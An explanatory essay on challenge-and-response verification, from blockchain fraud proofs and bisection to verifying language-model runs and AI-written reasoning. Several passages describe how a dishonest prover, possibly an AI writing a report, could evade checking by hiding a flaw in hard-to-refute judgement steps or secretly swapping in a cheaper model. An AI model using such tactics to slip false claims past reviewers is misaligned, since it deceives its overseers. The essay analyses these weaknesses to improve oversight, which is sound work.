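# Verifying machine-generated reasoning through challenge and response

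## How does checking by challenge work?

Checking by challenge is a method for deciding whether to accept a claim without examining all of it. Someone states the claim, and anyone else may object within a fixed period. If someone objects, a third party examines only the objection. Theoretical computer scientists developed the method for computations too large for the person who needs the answer to repeat. Operators of blockchains (public ledgers that many computers maintain together) now use it to protect deposits worth billions of dollars. AI models write proofs, literature reviews and assessments faster than anyone can read them, so it would be useful to know whether the method also works for reasoning. It works for computations under conditions that are fairly easy to state, but reasoning may not meet those conditions.

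The *prover* makes the claim and defends it. A *challenger* is anyone who tries to show that the claim is false. The *judge* decides between them, and can be a program, a person, a vote or a model. The judge is normally the weakest party, because it would not need the other two if it could work out the answer alone.

A system with these roles is *sound* if it rejects false claims, except with some small stated probability. Suppose a prover claims that 8,633 is prime. A challenger replies with 89 × 97, and the judge multiplies, gets 8,633 and rejects the claim. The pair of factors is a *witness of error*, a short piece of evidence that the judge can check without trusting whoever sent it. A system is *complete* if it accepts true claims that the prover defends honestly. For example, 8,641 is prime, so a malicious challenger can't refute that claim, because no two whole numbers greater than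 1 multiply to 8,641.

In *Towards a Mechanization of Fraud Proof Games in Lean*, Ceresa and Sánchez express the same two demands as strategies. An honest challenger must have a way to debunk any false computation, and an honest prover must have a way to answer every challenge to a true one. They wrote such strategies for some basic games of this kind and proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, that the strategies win.

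### Redo it, demand a proof, or wait for objections

The simplest check is to redo the work. This requires no trust, but it takes as much effort as doing it the first time, and a judge who could spare that effort would have had little reason to delegate the work.

The judge can instead require a proof in advance. Cryptographers have developed short proofs that a program ran correctly, which a judge can check in a fraction of the time the program took. Making such a proof takes the prover several orders of magnitude more work than the computation itself, according to Nehab and Teixeira (2022) in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*. Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding*, report that a single server can typically prove computations of around 100 million gates (elementary logical operations), far below the scale of modern workloads.

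The remaining option is *optimistic verification*, which accepts a claim unless someone successfully challenges it within a set time. If claims are mostly right, this takes very little work beyond the computation itself, because the prover only adds a little bookkeeping and the judge does nothing unless there is a challenge. However, every result stays provisional until the time runs out. *Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that the method also presupposes at least one honest and diligent watcher, and that watching isn't worth the effort when claims are nearly always right (the *verifier's dilemma*).

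### Two answers and a weak judge

*Refereed delegation* is the version of this idea with the clearest guarantee. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) considered a weak client that hands a computation to several powerful servers and trusts none of them. Their protocol gives the client the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest. Their fuller account, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), includes a prototype for ordinary Windows programs, which they ran on live cloud servers. *Refereed Learning* (2025) applied the set-up to machine learning, where two competing provers help a learner with limited resources assess black-box models more accurately and efficiently.

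If all the servers return the same result, the client accepts it. If two results differ, the client has to find out which server is wrong without repeating the computation. It does this by *bisection*, repeatedly halving the disputed stretch of the computation until the disagreement is narrowed to a single step.

Each party needs a compact way to commit to its machine's *state* at a given moment, which is everything the machine holds, including its whole memory. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same string. A party that sends the hash of a state therefore commits to that exact state without sending it. Nehab and Teixeira describe how the parties build these hashes as a tree. They hash each word of memory, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one hash remains at the top. Later, a party can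 prove what a word of memory contained by supplying only the hashes along one path through the tree.

Suppose the parties dispute a computation of 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$) steps. They agree on the starting state but disagree on the final one. Suppose also that the prover altered a value at step 700,000, and its states differ from the true ones from then on. The judge asks both parties for the hash of the state after step 524,288, the halfway point. The hashes match, so the disagreement begins in the second half. The judge then asks for the hashes after step 786,432, halfway through the remaining steps. These differ, so the disagreement begins between the two points checked.

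| Round | Judge asks for the state after step | Hashes | Disagreement now lies between the states after steps | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | match | 524,288 and 1,048,576 | 524,288 |
| 2 | 786,432 | differ | 524,288 and 786,432 | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | match | 655,360 and 786,432 | 131,072 |
| 4 | 720,896 | differ | 655,360 and 720,896 | 65,536 |
| 10 | 699,392 | match | 699,392 and 700,416 | 1,024 |
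| 20 | 699,999 | match | 699,999 and 700,000 | 1 |

After 20 halvings, the parties agree on the state after step 699,999 and disagree on the state after step 700,000. The judge asks the prover for the few words of memory that the instruction at step 700,000 reads or writes, together with the hash paths that tie them to the agreed state. The judge checks the paths, *re-executes* that instruction, which is the only step of the computation it ever runs, and computes the new hash. If the result matches the hash the prover claimed, the prover wins; otherwise, the challenger wins.

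In general, for a computation of $t$ steps on a machine with memory of size $s$ and hashes of length $k$, the judge's effort grows as $k \log t + k \log s$, while each party's grows as $t + ks \log t$. Doubling the length of the computation adds one round for the judge. The numbers in the example are realistic. Capretto, Ceresa and colleagues (2025), in *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)*, studied a small program that checks whether an item belongs to a list of 4,096 transactions. The compiled program runs for about $2^{21}$ instructions, so bisection takes 21 moves per player. They reduced this to 4 moves by splitting the dispute along the structure of the algorithm instead of its individual instructions.

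### Why one honest challenger is enough

The prover can also lie during the search by sending made-up hashes for the midpoints, but this does not help. Throughout the search, the parties agree on the state at the start of the disputed stretch and disagree on the state at its end. Because the honest party always reports the true state, the agreed state at the start is true and the liar's state at the end is false. Each halving preserves this, whatever the liar sends. When one step is left, the liar has to claim that a single instruction turns a true state into a false one, and the judge can see that this claim is wrong.

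That argument holds however many participants lie, although the number of liars does affect how much work is involved. When there are many participants, a dishonest party can also post the correct result and then lose on purpose, so an honest party cannot rely on someone else who appears to agree with it to defend its answer. Capretto and colleagues note that winning a single dispute does not show that the winner is right, and that blockchain systems therefore keep a claim in contention as long as any of its backers remains undefeated. But if the honest party has to fight every opponent in turn, an attacker can exhaust it by creating hundreds of false identities.

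Nehab and Teixeira solved this by making everyone commit at the outset to the hashes of all the intermediate states, and not only to the final one. Parties with the same commitment then cannot diverge later, so any of them can speak for the team, and the teams can meet in a knockout tournament. The number of matches the honest party plays grows with the logarithm of the number of opponents. In their test on a computation of about 10 billion instructions, one honest party defeated 300 dishonest ones in 128 minutes. (To keep the bookkeeping affordable at that size, the parties committed to widely spaced states first and to finer ones only where they disagreed.)

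An honest challenger must also be able to run the whole computation, have its input, and get messages to the judge in time. The computation must be deterministic so that two honest parties always get identical hashes, but runs of neural networks often aren't. Capretto and colleagues describe an attack that deprives challengers of the input. A group withholds a batch of transactions, and an accomplice posts a result that gives the attackers all the funds. Others can suspect fraud, but they can't contest the false result because they can't compute the correct one.

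### Optimistic rollups

The largest use of the method so far is in *optimistic rollups*. A rollup is a secondary ledger that processes transactions away from a main blockchain such as Ethereum and reports the results back to it. Computing on the main chain is slow and expensive, so rollups use it only to record results and settle disputes. The main chain accepts each result unless someone successfully challenges it during the *challenge window*. On Arbitrum One, one of the biggest rollups, provers post a result about every hour, and anyone has about seven days to dispute it.

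Whoever posts a result must also deposit a *bond*, money that they lose if they are wrong. Challengers must deposit one too, since baseless objections would otherwise be free. Arbitrum recommends 3,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) for posting a result, plus 555 and 79 ether for disputes at two successive levels of detail. The sums are this large partly because a false claim, even when it loses, can delay everybody's withdrawals for another week. Arbitrum One held about $3.4 billion in October 2024, and a week's return on that at 5% a year is about $3.27 million.

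The window lasts a week, although a bisection needs only a few dozen messages. In its *Stage 1 update* proposal, L2BEAT, a group that rates rollups, describes a major concern that an attacker will keep the challenger's messages off the main chain until the window closes. L2BEAT considered five days a comfortable minimum against weaker forms of this attack, and kept seven for rollups that aim at its strictest standard.

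As of 2025, Ceresa and Sánchez knew of no evidence that anyone had ever played out such a dispute on Arbitrum or on Optimism, a similar rollup. They regard this as the intended outcome, since a prover who is sure to lose the bond has no reason to lie. That seems plausible, but the record would look the same if nobody had attempted a serious attack, so it is weak evidence about how well the system would withstand one.

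Some operators have meanwhile moved towards requiring proofs in advance. Base, a rollup started by the exchange Coinbase, found its old system burdensome because a dispute could take dozens of transactions and, if fully played out, hundreds of ether in bonds. More seriously, Base warns in its technical documentation that an incorrect result can become final if honest challengers cannot fund a dispute against every false claim. The replacement requires a proof with every claim, either cryptographic or a signature from sealed hardware that re-ran the transactions. It was live by May 21, 2026, according to The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization*. Anyone may still challenge a false claim that the hardware has signed, using a cryptographic proof to overturn it. Base's *Faster Withdrawals* gives the later windows as five days for a claim with one kind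 of proof and one day for a claim with both. Optimism (2026) has announced that it will make cryptographic proofs standard in its software too.

For computations, proofs supplied in advance are increasingly replacing the optimistic approach of waiting for objections, as they become easier to produce. Nobody can produce a proof of that kind for a literature review, so the optimistic approach remains interesting for reasoning.

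### Objecting in a single message

*Naysayer proofs*, by Seres, Glaeser and Bonneau, combines the two approaches. The prover posts a proof along with the result, and the judge accepts both without checking the proof. Anyone else can check it during the challenge window. A challenger who finds it invalid posts a *naysayer proof*, a single message that points to the flaw, and the judge checks only that message. No back-and-forth search is needed, because the prover has already posted the whole proof.

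The general construction treats the proof as a record of the value on every wire in a circuit built from simple logic gates. If the record is wrong, at least one gate has an output that does not follow from its inputs. The challenger sends the number of that gate, and the judge inspects the wires attached to it. The message and the check stay the same size however large the circuit is. Many practical proofs consist largely of hashes. For these, the challenger points to one hash that does not match its input data, and the judge recomputes that hash.

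A successful bisection shows that the prover's result is wrong, whereas a successful naysayer proof shows only that the prover's *proof* is invalid, and the result may still be correct. The judge never certifies anything. If an objection fails, the judge records only that it was inconclusive. A forged naysayer proof could get a true claim rejected, which harms completeness, but could not get a false one accepted.

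The scheme depends on at least one honest party willing to object, and on a public message board that an attacker cannot block. When a system shuffles encrypted items, as some electronic voting schemes do, a short proof that an item is missing requires the secret behind that item, so only someone who holds the secret can object this way. Challengers may also want payment, and Avitabile, Siniscalchi and Visconti (2025), in *Rewardable Naysayer Proofs*, warn of front-running, in which a bystander copies a challenger's disproof and collects the reward first.

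### A report with 1,000 steps

Suppose a language model writes a report concluding that a medical treatment works. Its argument has 1,000 steps. Some are arithmetic, some state what a trial found, and some are judgements, for instance that two groups of patients are similar enough to compare. One step is false, and the conclusion depends on it.

A doctor who checks the whole report has to examine up to 1,000 steps to find the bad one. Checking 100 steps at random gives a one in ten chance of including the bad step, and the doctor still has to recognise it. Under optimistic verification, the report stands unless a challenger objects within a set period. The challenger reads the whole report, names one step and says what is wrong with it. The judge then reads only that step and whatever it relies on.

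Bisection does not fit this case well. The two servers had each run the same program, so the judge could ask both for the state at any midpoint and compare. A challenger to the report has no second list of 1,000 steps that should match the report's, because another reviewer of the same trials would have written a different argument, possibly a good one. The naysayer's objection is closer to what is needed, but it has the same limitation here. If a step is shown to be false, the report no longer supports its conclusion, though the treatment may still work.

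The last step is also harder for the judge to settle in the report. In the computation, the judge ran step 700,000 and looked at the result. If the false step in the report is the one about the two groups of patients, the judge has no instruction to run and needs another way to decide whether the challenger is right.

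## Why does re-running a model not check its reasoning?

A language model is a program, so the report on the medical treatment came from a computation that someone could repeat. The computer produced the report by carrying out a very long series of multiplications and additions on the prompt and the model's *weights* (the numbers it learned in training). Several groups have built systems in which a challenger can dispute that computation. These systems settle whether the model ran as claimed, but not whether the treatment works.

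### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Conway, So and colleagues (2024) built *opML*, an early system of this kind for Ethereum. The blockchain can't run a language model itself. By their figure, just multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes over 3 billion gas (the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation), far more than fits into a block. In opML, the prover runs the model on its own machine and posts only the result. If someone objects, the parties use a second version of the same program, compiled for a simple simulated processor, and bisect its run down to one instruction. A program on the blockchain then executes that instruction.

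The simulated processor was slow and could address only 4 GB of memory, while a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters took up about 26 GB. Conway and colleagues solved this by splitting the dispute into two phases. A neural network is a graph of connected operations, such as matrix multiplications. The parties first bisect these operations to find the one they dispute, running them at full speed on their own hardware. Only the disputed operation then goes to the simulated processor, which fetches data in pieces as needed. With this method, the LLaMA model ran within 32 GB on an ordinary PC without a GPU (the kind of chip that usually runs such models). Conway and colleagues did not report how long a dispute takes.

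*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) adapts refereed delegation to both training and *inference*, the running of a trained model. Training consists of many steps that each adjust the weights a little. The provers save the model's state at intervals and send the judge the hashes, and the judge finds the first interval in which they diverge. The provers re-run that interval with more frequent checkpoints, and repeat the process until one training step remains. They then send a hash for every operation in that step, and the judge looks at the first one on which they differ. If they disagree about the operation or its inputs, the judge can settle the dispute from the model's graph and the hashes. If they disagree only about the output, the judge has to compute it.

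With 20 checkpoints at each level, the provers repeat less than 6% of the training during a dispute. The single operation takes the judge about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

### Why honest machines disagree

Both systems need two honest parties to get identical results, but on ordinary hardware honest parties often get different ones. Computers store fractions to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

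A GPU splits a long sum among many parallel threads. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order in which it combines the parts can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. This changes the result only slightly, but a language model writes by choosing one *token* (a word or part of a word) after another, and a slight change can decide between two tokens that are almost tied. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the rest of the text can then diverge. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that 4 of 20 repeat runs on a GPU produced different text, even though the model and input were unchanged. In a system with bonds, an honest prover could lose money because of such a difference.

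opML avoids the problem with arithmetic that rounds in the same way everywhere, at a small cost in accuracy. Verde comes with a library, RepOps, that fixes the order of the additions. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum. RepOps computes different entries in parallel, since they don't affect each other, but adds up the terms of each entry strictly in sequence. The results are then identical on different GPUs, but they take longer. On an A100 GPU, inference with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters took 58% longer and training took 67% longer. On the smaller T4, training took 374% longer. These costs arise on every run, disputed or not, and at least two provers have to do the whole job. RepOps also worked only on a single GPU per prover, whereas large models run on many at once.

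Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, tolerated small differences in results instead of fixing the order of additions. They ran each model on four kinds of GPU, recorded how far the results of every operation differed, and tripled the largest differences to get a tolerance. A challenger repeats the prover's run and objects only if the outputs differ by more than the tolerance. The prover then cuts the network into pieces, the challenger picks the first piece whose output is out of tolerance, and they repeat this within that piece until one operation is left. If the prover's result is further off than rounding can plausibly explain, a simple check against a theoretical bound settles the dispute. Otherwise, a committee re-runs the operation and votes on whether the result is within the measured tolerance.

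TAO's overhead was much lower. The settings it requires slowed a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters by 0.3%. Across four models, a dispute took 11 to 13 rounds and used about 2 million gas, and the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as one pass through the network.

A tolerance also gives a dishonest prover some room to alter the computation. Yao and colleagues attacked their own system by searching for small changes that would alter the model's output while keeping each operation within bounds. No attack succeeded against the measured tolerances, even after they loosened these threefold, and honest runs never triggered a dispute. The theoretical bounds were weaker. On the Qwen model, up to 2.4% of attacks succeeded against the version they adopted, and up to 12.6% against a looser worst-case version that allows for more rounding error. TAO therefore needs the committee,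 which must have an honest majority, whereas Verde needs only one honest prover.

Exact repetition has become easier since Verde. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) reports identical results in all 10,000 runs on H100 GPUs, although runs on an A100 never matched those on an H100. *Vosti* (2026) describes a system with machine-checked proofs that server load does not affect the results as long as the model and set-up stay the same.

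Cryptographic proofs now take fewer resources too. In 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that proving a computation takes at least 10,000 times the resources of running it. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a run of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Proofs in this system take 41 to 50 times as long as inference. But the prover must run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and in a test this version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions.

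### A faithful run can give a wrong answer

One use Alves and colleagues suggest for their system is AI judges in prediction markets, where people bet on events and a judge rules on what happened. Suppose people bet on whether a minister would leave office before June. In May she announced that she would leave in July, but the model misreads this and rules that she left in May. A challenger who re-runs the model with the same prompt and the same *seed* (a number that fixes the model's random choices) gets the same mistaken ruling, as would a committee of any size, and so has no grounds for a challenge. The system even counts the ruling as correct, because it defines a correct output as the unique result of running the declared model on the declared request.

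Conversely, a prover may secretly use a smaller, cheaper model that still answers the question well. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) points out that a judge who looks only at the answer's quality would be fooled about which model wrote it.

A verified run does show that nobody swapped the model or edited the text afterwards. If a model got 95% of similar questions right in tests, a reader who knows that this model wrote the answer has some reason to apply that figure to it, provided the prover couldn't try many seeds and keep the answer it liked best. For this reason, the seed in Sable depends on a number that the client supplies. But the reader can't tell from the run whether this answer is among the 5% that the model gets wrong.

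*Refereed Learning* describes the usual methods for verifying computation as poorly suited to assessing a model's accuracy, even when its code is known. With two competing provers, a learner can choose the better of two models while checking the ground truth only once. If the models predict how proteins interact, that check may be one laboratory experiment. The method still depends on that experiment, and no experiment can determine whether two groups of patients are "similar enough" to compare.

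### What an argument lacks

A challenger who disputes the report's argument, and not the run that produced it, has to do without three things that made bisection work.

Finding errors by comparing two runs depends on each step having one correct result. When two provers in Verde report different outputs for the same operation, at least one of them must be wrong. But two honest reviewers of the same trials will write different arguments without either being at fault, so the point where their arguments diverge doesn't show where an error is.

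TAO's tolerances don't help with checking reasoning. Yao and colleagues could measure them because all four GPUs ran the same calculation and produced similar results. But honest reviewers can reach opposite conclusions, and a tolerance wide enough to cover both would allow almost any argument. The challenger therefore has to find a fault in the report itself.

There is also no program to act as judge. A person, a panel or another model has to decide a dispute over whether two groups of patients are comparable, and any of them can be wrong. TAO's committee votes too, but its members repeat one calculation, so an honest member with a working GPU should vote correctly. An honest doctor can still misjudge whether the patients are comparable. Refereed delegation needed only one honest challenger because its judge could not get the last step wrong. With a fallible judge, a challenger who is right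 can lose, and a persuasive objection can defeat a true claim.

If the argument were translated into formal logic, a program could again check it, but only in part. Marro, Yu and colleagues note in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) that people who use formal tools still have to understand what the tools do and make sure that the inputs are well specified. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from the premise that the groups are comparable, but it can't confirm that premise.

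Finally, there may be no short witness of error. An arithmetic slip is easy to point to, but many of the faults that matter in a literature review are not:

- **An omission.** The report leaves out a trial that found harm. Every sentence in it may be true, so there is no false step to name. A challenger who knows of the trial can cite it, but then has to show that including it would change the conclusion, which may mean redoing the analysis.
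- **A hidden premise.** The argument works only if patients who dropped out of a trial fared as well as those who stayed, and the report never says so. The challenger has to put the premise into words, and the prover can deny having relied on it.
- **An ambiguous term.** "Works" means "lowers blood pressure" in step 40 and "prevents strokes" in the conclusion. Each sentence is true in one of the two senses.
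- **A slanted overall judgement.** The prover faced 20 borderline decisions about which trials to include, and each time chose the option that favoured the treatment. Each decision is defensible. If the prover had tossed a fair coin each time, the chance of this pattern would be about one in a million. But to see that something is wrong, the judge has to examine all 20 decisions and agree that they were borderline.

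### Where errors leave witnesses

Marro and colleagues wanted to compare AI models on questions so hard that people can no longer write reliable answer keys. They observed that a reader who can't confirm that a 50-page proof is valid can often still check an alleged error in one step. They call a domain *witness-admitting* if incorrect answers have witnesses, meaning evidence of error that a judge can check by reading only a local excerpt of the answer. Their examples of witnesses include a counterexample to a lemma, a test case that a program fails, and two passages that contradict each other.

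They also say that some domains lack this structure, including subjective evaluation and claims that something exists when the prover doesn't say how to find it. If the report says that some trial somewhere has found a benefit, a challenger would have to read every trial ever conducted to refute it. A system could avoid this by requiring the prover to name the trial, so that the challenger has only one to read.

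Marro and colleagues address gaps and ambiguities in a similar way, by letting challengers object to more than outright errors. A challenger may argue that the question is ill-posed, for instance by giving two incompatible readings that lead to different answers. If the judge agrees, the question is void and neither side wins. A challenger may also argue that the answer is obscure, by pointing to a major claim that has no justification. This second objection lets challengers contest some hidden premises, because they only have to show that a step is missing, not that it is false. It also weakens completeness somewhat, since an honest prover can now lose over a step that was sound but unexplained. The objection does little to expose the omitted trial or the 20 slanted decisions, which leave no visible gap in the text.

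In Marro and colleagues' scheme, a judge with a limited budget for each objection upholds it, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. The judge must never uphold an invalid objection, so an upheld objection shows that the answer contains an error. If the judge upholds no objection, the answer has survived scrutiny by these challengers, under this judge and budget, but may still be wrong. They consider this the strongest guarantee available when nobody can check answers as a whole.

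The requirement on the judge is hard to meet. A program that executes one instruction meets it, but a panel of experts doesn't, because it will sometimes uphold a bad objection. Marro and colleagues tried their method only in mathematics, and they warn against applying it to domains where errors don't leave witnesses. They leave open whether it could work for policy analysis or ethics.

The absence of a challenge is also much better evidence for a computation than for the medical report. An honest challenger who re-runs a deterministic program is certain to notice a wrong result, so an unchallenged result is right if at least one such challenger is watching and able to object. But an honest challenger can read the medical report carefully and still miss the false step. The *detection probability* is the chance that a challenger who examines a false claim finds and demonstrates the flaw. It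 is practically 1 for the re-run and unknown for the report.

The chance of finding a witness can be low even when one certainly exists. For instance, the factors of a very large composite number are easy to check but may be extremely hard to find. A dishonest prover could try to write an argument whose flaw is just as hard to find.

### Five kinds of claim

How much a challenger can achieve depends on the kind of claim:

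| Kind of claim | What a challenger could show | Who could judge it | What may escape challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | A step that gives a different result on re-execution | A program | Very little, if a challenger can repeat the run |
| Formal proof | A line that breaks the rules, or a formal statement that differs from the intended one | A proof checker for the line; a person or model for the statement | A misstatement that nobody notices |
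| Informal proof | A counterexample, an invalid step or an unexplained gap | An expert or a model; sometimes a program, for a counterexample | A subtle flaw in a long argument |
| Sourced factual claim | A passage in the source that contradicts the claim, or a better source | Anyone who can read the passage; an expert, if sources conflict | Omitted evidence, or an error in the source itself |
| Forecast or value judgement | A false premise, or probabilities or standards that contradict each other | A person, a panel or a model | The overall weighing of reasons |

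Formal proofs hardly need a challenger, because a proof checker can usually verify every line. People can still disagree about whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

Forecasts are hard to refute even after the event. If a forecaster gives a treatment a 70% chance of approval and the regulator rejects it, the forecast may still have been a good one. Only a long record of forecasts would show whether events rated at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Value judgements can't be checked even this way, since two people can agree on every fact about a treatment and still disagree about whether its benefits justify its side effects.

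The medical report contains several of these kinds. A program can check its arithmetic, and a challenger who doubts what it says about a trial can quote the trial. The claim that two groups of patients are similar enough to compare depends largely on weighing reasons. It is the hardest for a challenger to disprove, so a dishonest prover who understands this will put the false step there.

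## Who has a reason to look for errors, and how much must be at stake?

Someone has to read the medical report closely enough to notice the false step, and also read many reports with no errors, because nobody knows in advance which one contains the lie. On a rollup, software does this work, and *Looking for Attention* estimates that running it costs $200 to $600 a month. A specialist may need days to check a literature review against the original trials, and will want a reason to do so.

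Rollups reward whoever finds an error with part of the prover's bond. *Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes doing the same for almost any task, including software security audits and tool recommendations.

### Bonds for any task

Under the Operator protocol, a client publishes a task with its goal, data and permitted methods. Provers offer to do it and put up bonds. The network picks either the first prover to post a large enough bond or a random one. The prover then posts an answer with supporting evidence, and a challenge window opens. If nobody objects, the answer becomes final and the prover gets the bond back.

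A challenger also posts a bond, along with the case against the answer. The network appoints one or more judges, who commit to their votes before revealing them. The judges have bonds at stake too, because each ruling opens a new challenge window in which anyone can dispute it before a new judge. Appeals continue until a ruling goes unchallenged.

The protocol depends on one condition:

$$B > \frac{F}{P_e}$$

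Here $B$ is the bond, $F$ is the cost of challenging, and $P_e$ is the estimated probability that the answer contains an error. If a challenge costs $10 and one answer in 50 is wrong, a bond above $500 gives challengers an expected profit. Shi and Joo apply the condition to provers, challengers and judges. They conclude that when it holds, correctness is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

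The condition reasonably describes when a challenge pays, but it doesn't establish that conclusion. If the threat works and only one answer in 10,000 is now wrong, the bond has to exceed $100,000. If every prover is honest, $P_e$ is zero and no bond is large enough, so challengers stop looking for errors and lying becomes safe again. This problem is called the verifier's dilemma.

The condition also omits the prover's gain from lying. Shi and Joo show that a liar's expected loss exceeds the challenger's costs, but a liar would compare that loss with the gain from the lie. In that step they also use $P_e$ for the chance that someone challenges a false answer, which is a different quantity, since a prover might lie every time and get caught one time in ten.

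Finally, Shi and Joo assume that at least one participant can detect and demonstrate any error at finite cost. That assumption is in doubt for the medical report. They limit the protocol to tasks whose errors people can feasibly expose, and they admit that challengers may think errors too unlikely to look for. These limits make the claim much narrower than "arbitrary tasks" suggests.

### A game between prover and challenger

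A small *inspection game* shows how large the bond and the reward need to be. The calculation is original but follows published models of rollups, adding the chance that a challenger reads a false claim and misses the flaw.

The prover gains $G$ from a false claim that survives, loses the bond $B$ if caught, and gets nothing extra for telling the truth. The challenger decides whether to check without knowing if the claim is false, and checking costs $c$. A challenger who checks a false claim finds and demonstrates the flaw with probability $d$, the detection probability, and then earns a reward $R$. The judge always rules correctly.

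If the prover never lied, the challenger would save the cost of checking, and the prover could then lie safely. If the prover always lied, the challenger would always check, and a prover who was likely enough to be caught would stop lying. The game therefore settles into a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each side varies its behaviour just enough that the other gains nothing by switching. If the prover lies with probability $q$, the challenger breaks even when

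$$q\,d\,R = c, \quad\text{so}\quad q = \frac{c}{dR}.$$

If the challenger catches a false claim with probability $x$, lying and honesty pay the prover equally when

$$(1-x)\,G = x\,B, \quad\text{so}\quad x = \frac{G}{G+B}.$$

If $G$ = $B$ = 1,000, $c$ = 10, $R$ = 500, and a challenger who checks a false claim always finds the flaw ($d$ = 1), the prover lies 2% of the time. The challenger checks half of all claims and so catches half of the lies, which leaves 1% of claims both false and accepted.

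Now suppose that a challenger finds the flaw only one time in ten ($d$ = 0.1). Even if the challenger reads every claim, the prover still gains an average of 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 800 from each lie. The prover therefore lies every time, and 90% of claims are false and accepted. The challenger also makes an average profit of 40 per claim, so frequent, profitable challenges are not evidence that a system is sound.

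To make lying unprofitable even against a challenger who reads everything, the bond has to satisfy

$$B \ge G\,\frac{1-d}{d}.$$

With $d$ = 0.1, that is 9,000. The reward also has to grow as flaws become harder to find:

| Detection probability | Smallest bond that can deter a lie worth 1,000 | Reward that keeps false claims down to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 9,000 | 5,000 |
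| 0.01 | 99,000 | 50,000 |

A larger bond is not enough by itself. If $d$ = 0.1, the bond is just above 9,000 and the challenger's reward stays at 500, the prover still lies 20% of the time, and about 18% of all claims are false and accepted. Giving half the bond to the challenger reduces that 18% to about 2%.

A larger bond can even let more false claims survive if the reward stays the same. With $d$ = 1, raising the bond from 1,000 to 9,000 leaves the share of false claims at 2%, but false claims that survive rise from 1% to 1.8% of all claims. The challenger checks less often because the prover now loses more when caught, so fewer checks are enough to offset the gain from lying.

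Whoever sets the bond for the medical report would have to guess $d$, and the guess could be badly wrong because a dishonest prover chooses where to hide the flaw.

### Why the same game looks safe on a rollup

Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, analysed almost the same game with $d$ = 1, but added a loss for challengers who let a false claim through. They too found no equilibrium in which the prover is always honest, as long as challengers earn money only by catching lies. But failures can be very rare. In their example, a check costs $1, the prover's bond is $1 million, the challenger loses $100,000 if a false claim gets through, and the prover steals $1 billion if a lie succeeds. About one claim in a million is false, and about one in a billion is both false and accepted.

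These odds hold only if challengers almost never miss a flaw. With the same bond and amount to steal, lying is profitable unless a challenger who looks finds at least 99.9% of flaws. Re-execution easily meets that standard, but probably no reader of medical reports does.

In this model, false claims are nearly four times as common with 12 challengers as with one, because each challenger checks less often when it expects to share the reward. The chance that at least one of them will check stays the same. Mamageishvili and Felten therefore recommend having as few challengers as possible, with some to spare in case others go offline.

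Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, models a challenger who can object without checking, at the risk of losing a bond. In the paper's example, a search costs 1/24 of the bond and a successful attack brings in 24 times the bond. Landis presents an equilibrium in which the prover is honest only 67 times in 96. That result seems to be a mistake, since a challenger facing such a prover would earn more by always searching. With the same payoffs, the prover lies one time in 12 in equilibrium, and one lie in 25 succeeds. The main conclusion still holds, because some lies remain in equilibrium.

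The attacker in Li's *On the Incentive Compatibility of Optimistic Blockchain Mechanisms* keeps the gain from an attack even when caught, but pays a larger penalty. In this model too, some attacks always go uncaught. Li also concludes that with enough challengers, nobody may monitor. That conclusion is less convincing, because under Li's payoffs, a challenger who started monitoring when nobody else did would collect the whole reward.

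Rollups have nevertheless worked so far. Li attributes this to an implicit reliance on altruists, and Arbitrum's documentation assumes at least one well-behaved active validator (a challenger, in the terms used here). Landis points to frequent users and traders, who run the software anyway because they need the data. If checking costs them nothing extra, Landis's model does have a stable outcome in which the prover is honest. The medical report may have similar readers, such as an insurer deciding whether to pay for the treatment. But Li warns that relying on a few such parties means trusting them, and that this trust may not hold as the sums grow.

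### Planting errors

Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, designed Truebit, a market for computations on Ethereum, to remove the need for altruists. They saw that paying people to check gives them no reason to check carefully, and that paying them for finding errors gives them no reason to look if they expect to find none, so they designed the market to ensure that there are errors to find.

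In Truebit, the prover prepares one correct and one incorrect answer and commits to the hashes of both. A random draw then determines which one the prover must submit, selecting the incorrect one on average once in every thousand tasks. Challengers can't tell a planted error from a correct answer without doing the computation, and those who report a planted error share a jackpot. The prover then reveals the correct answer, so the client still gets it.

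The jackpot has to be at least a thousand times the fair pay for one check. Clients fund it through a surcharge, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated at 5 to 50 times the cost of the task. The total payout halves with each additional challenge, to stop challengers from claiming several shares under false names. But an attacker who finds a planted error can submit a hundred challenges and reduce everybody's payout to almost nothing. Honest challengers may then leave, and the attacker can post a false result of their own. Teutsch and Reitwießner's defence relies on enough challengers choosing tasks at random, regardless of what happened to earlier jackpots.

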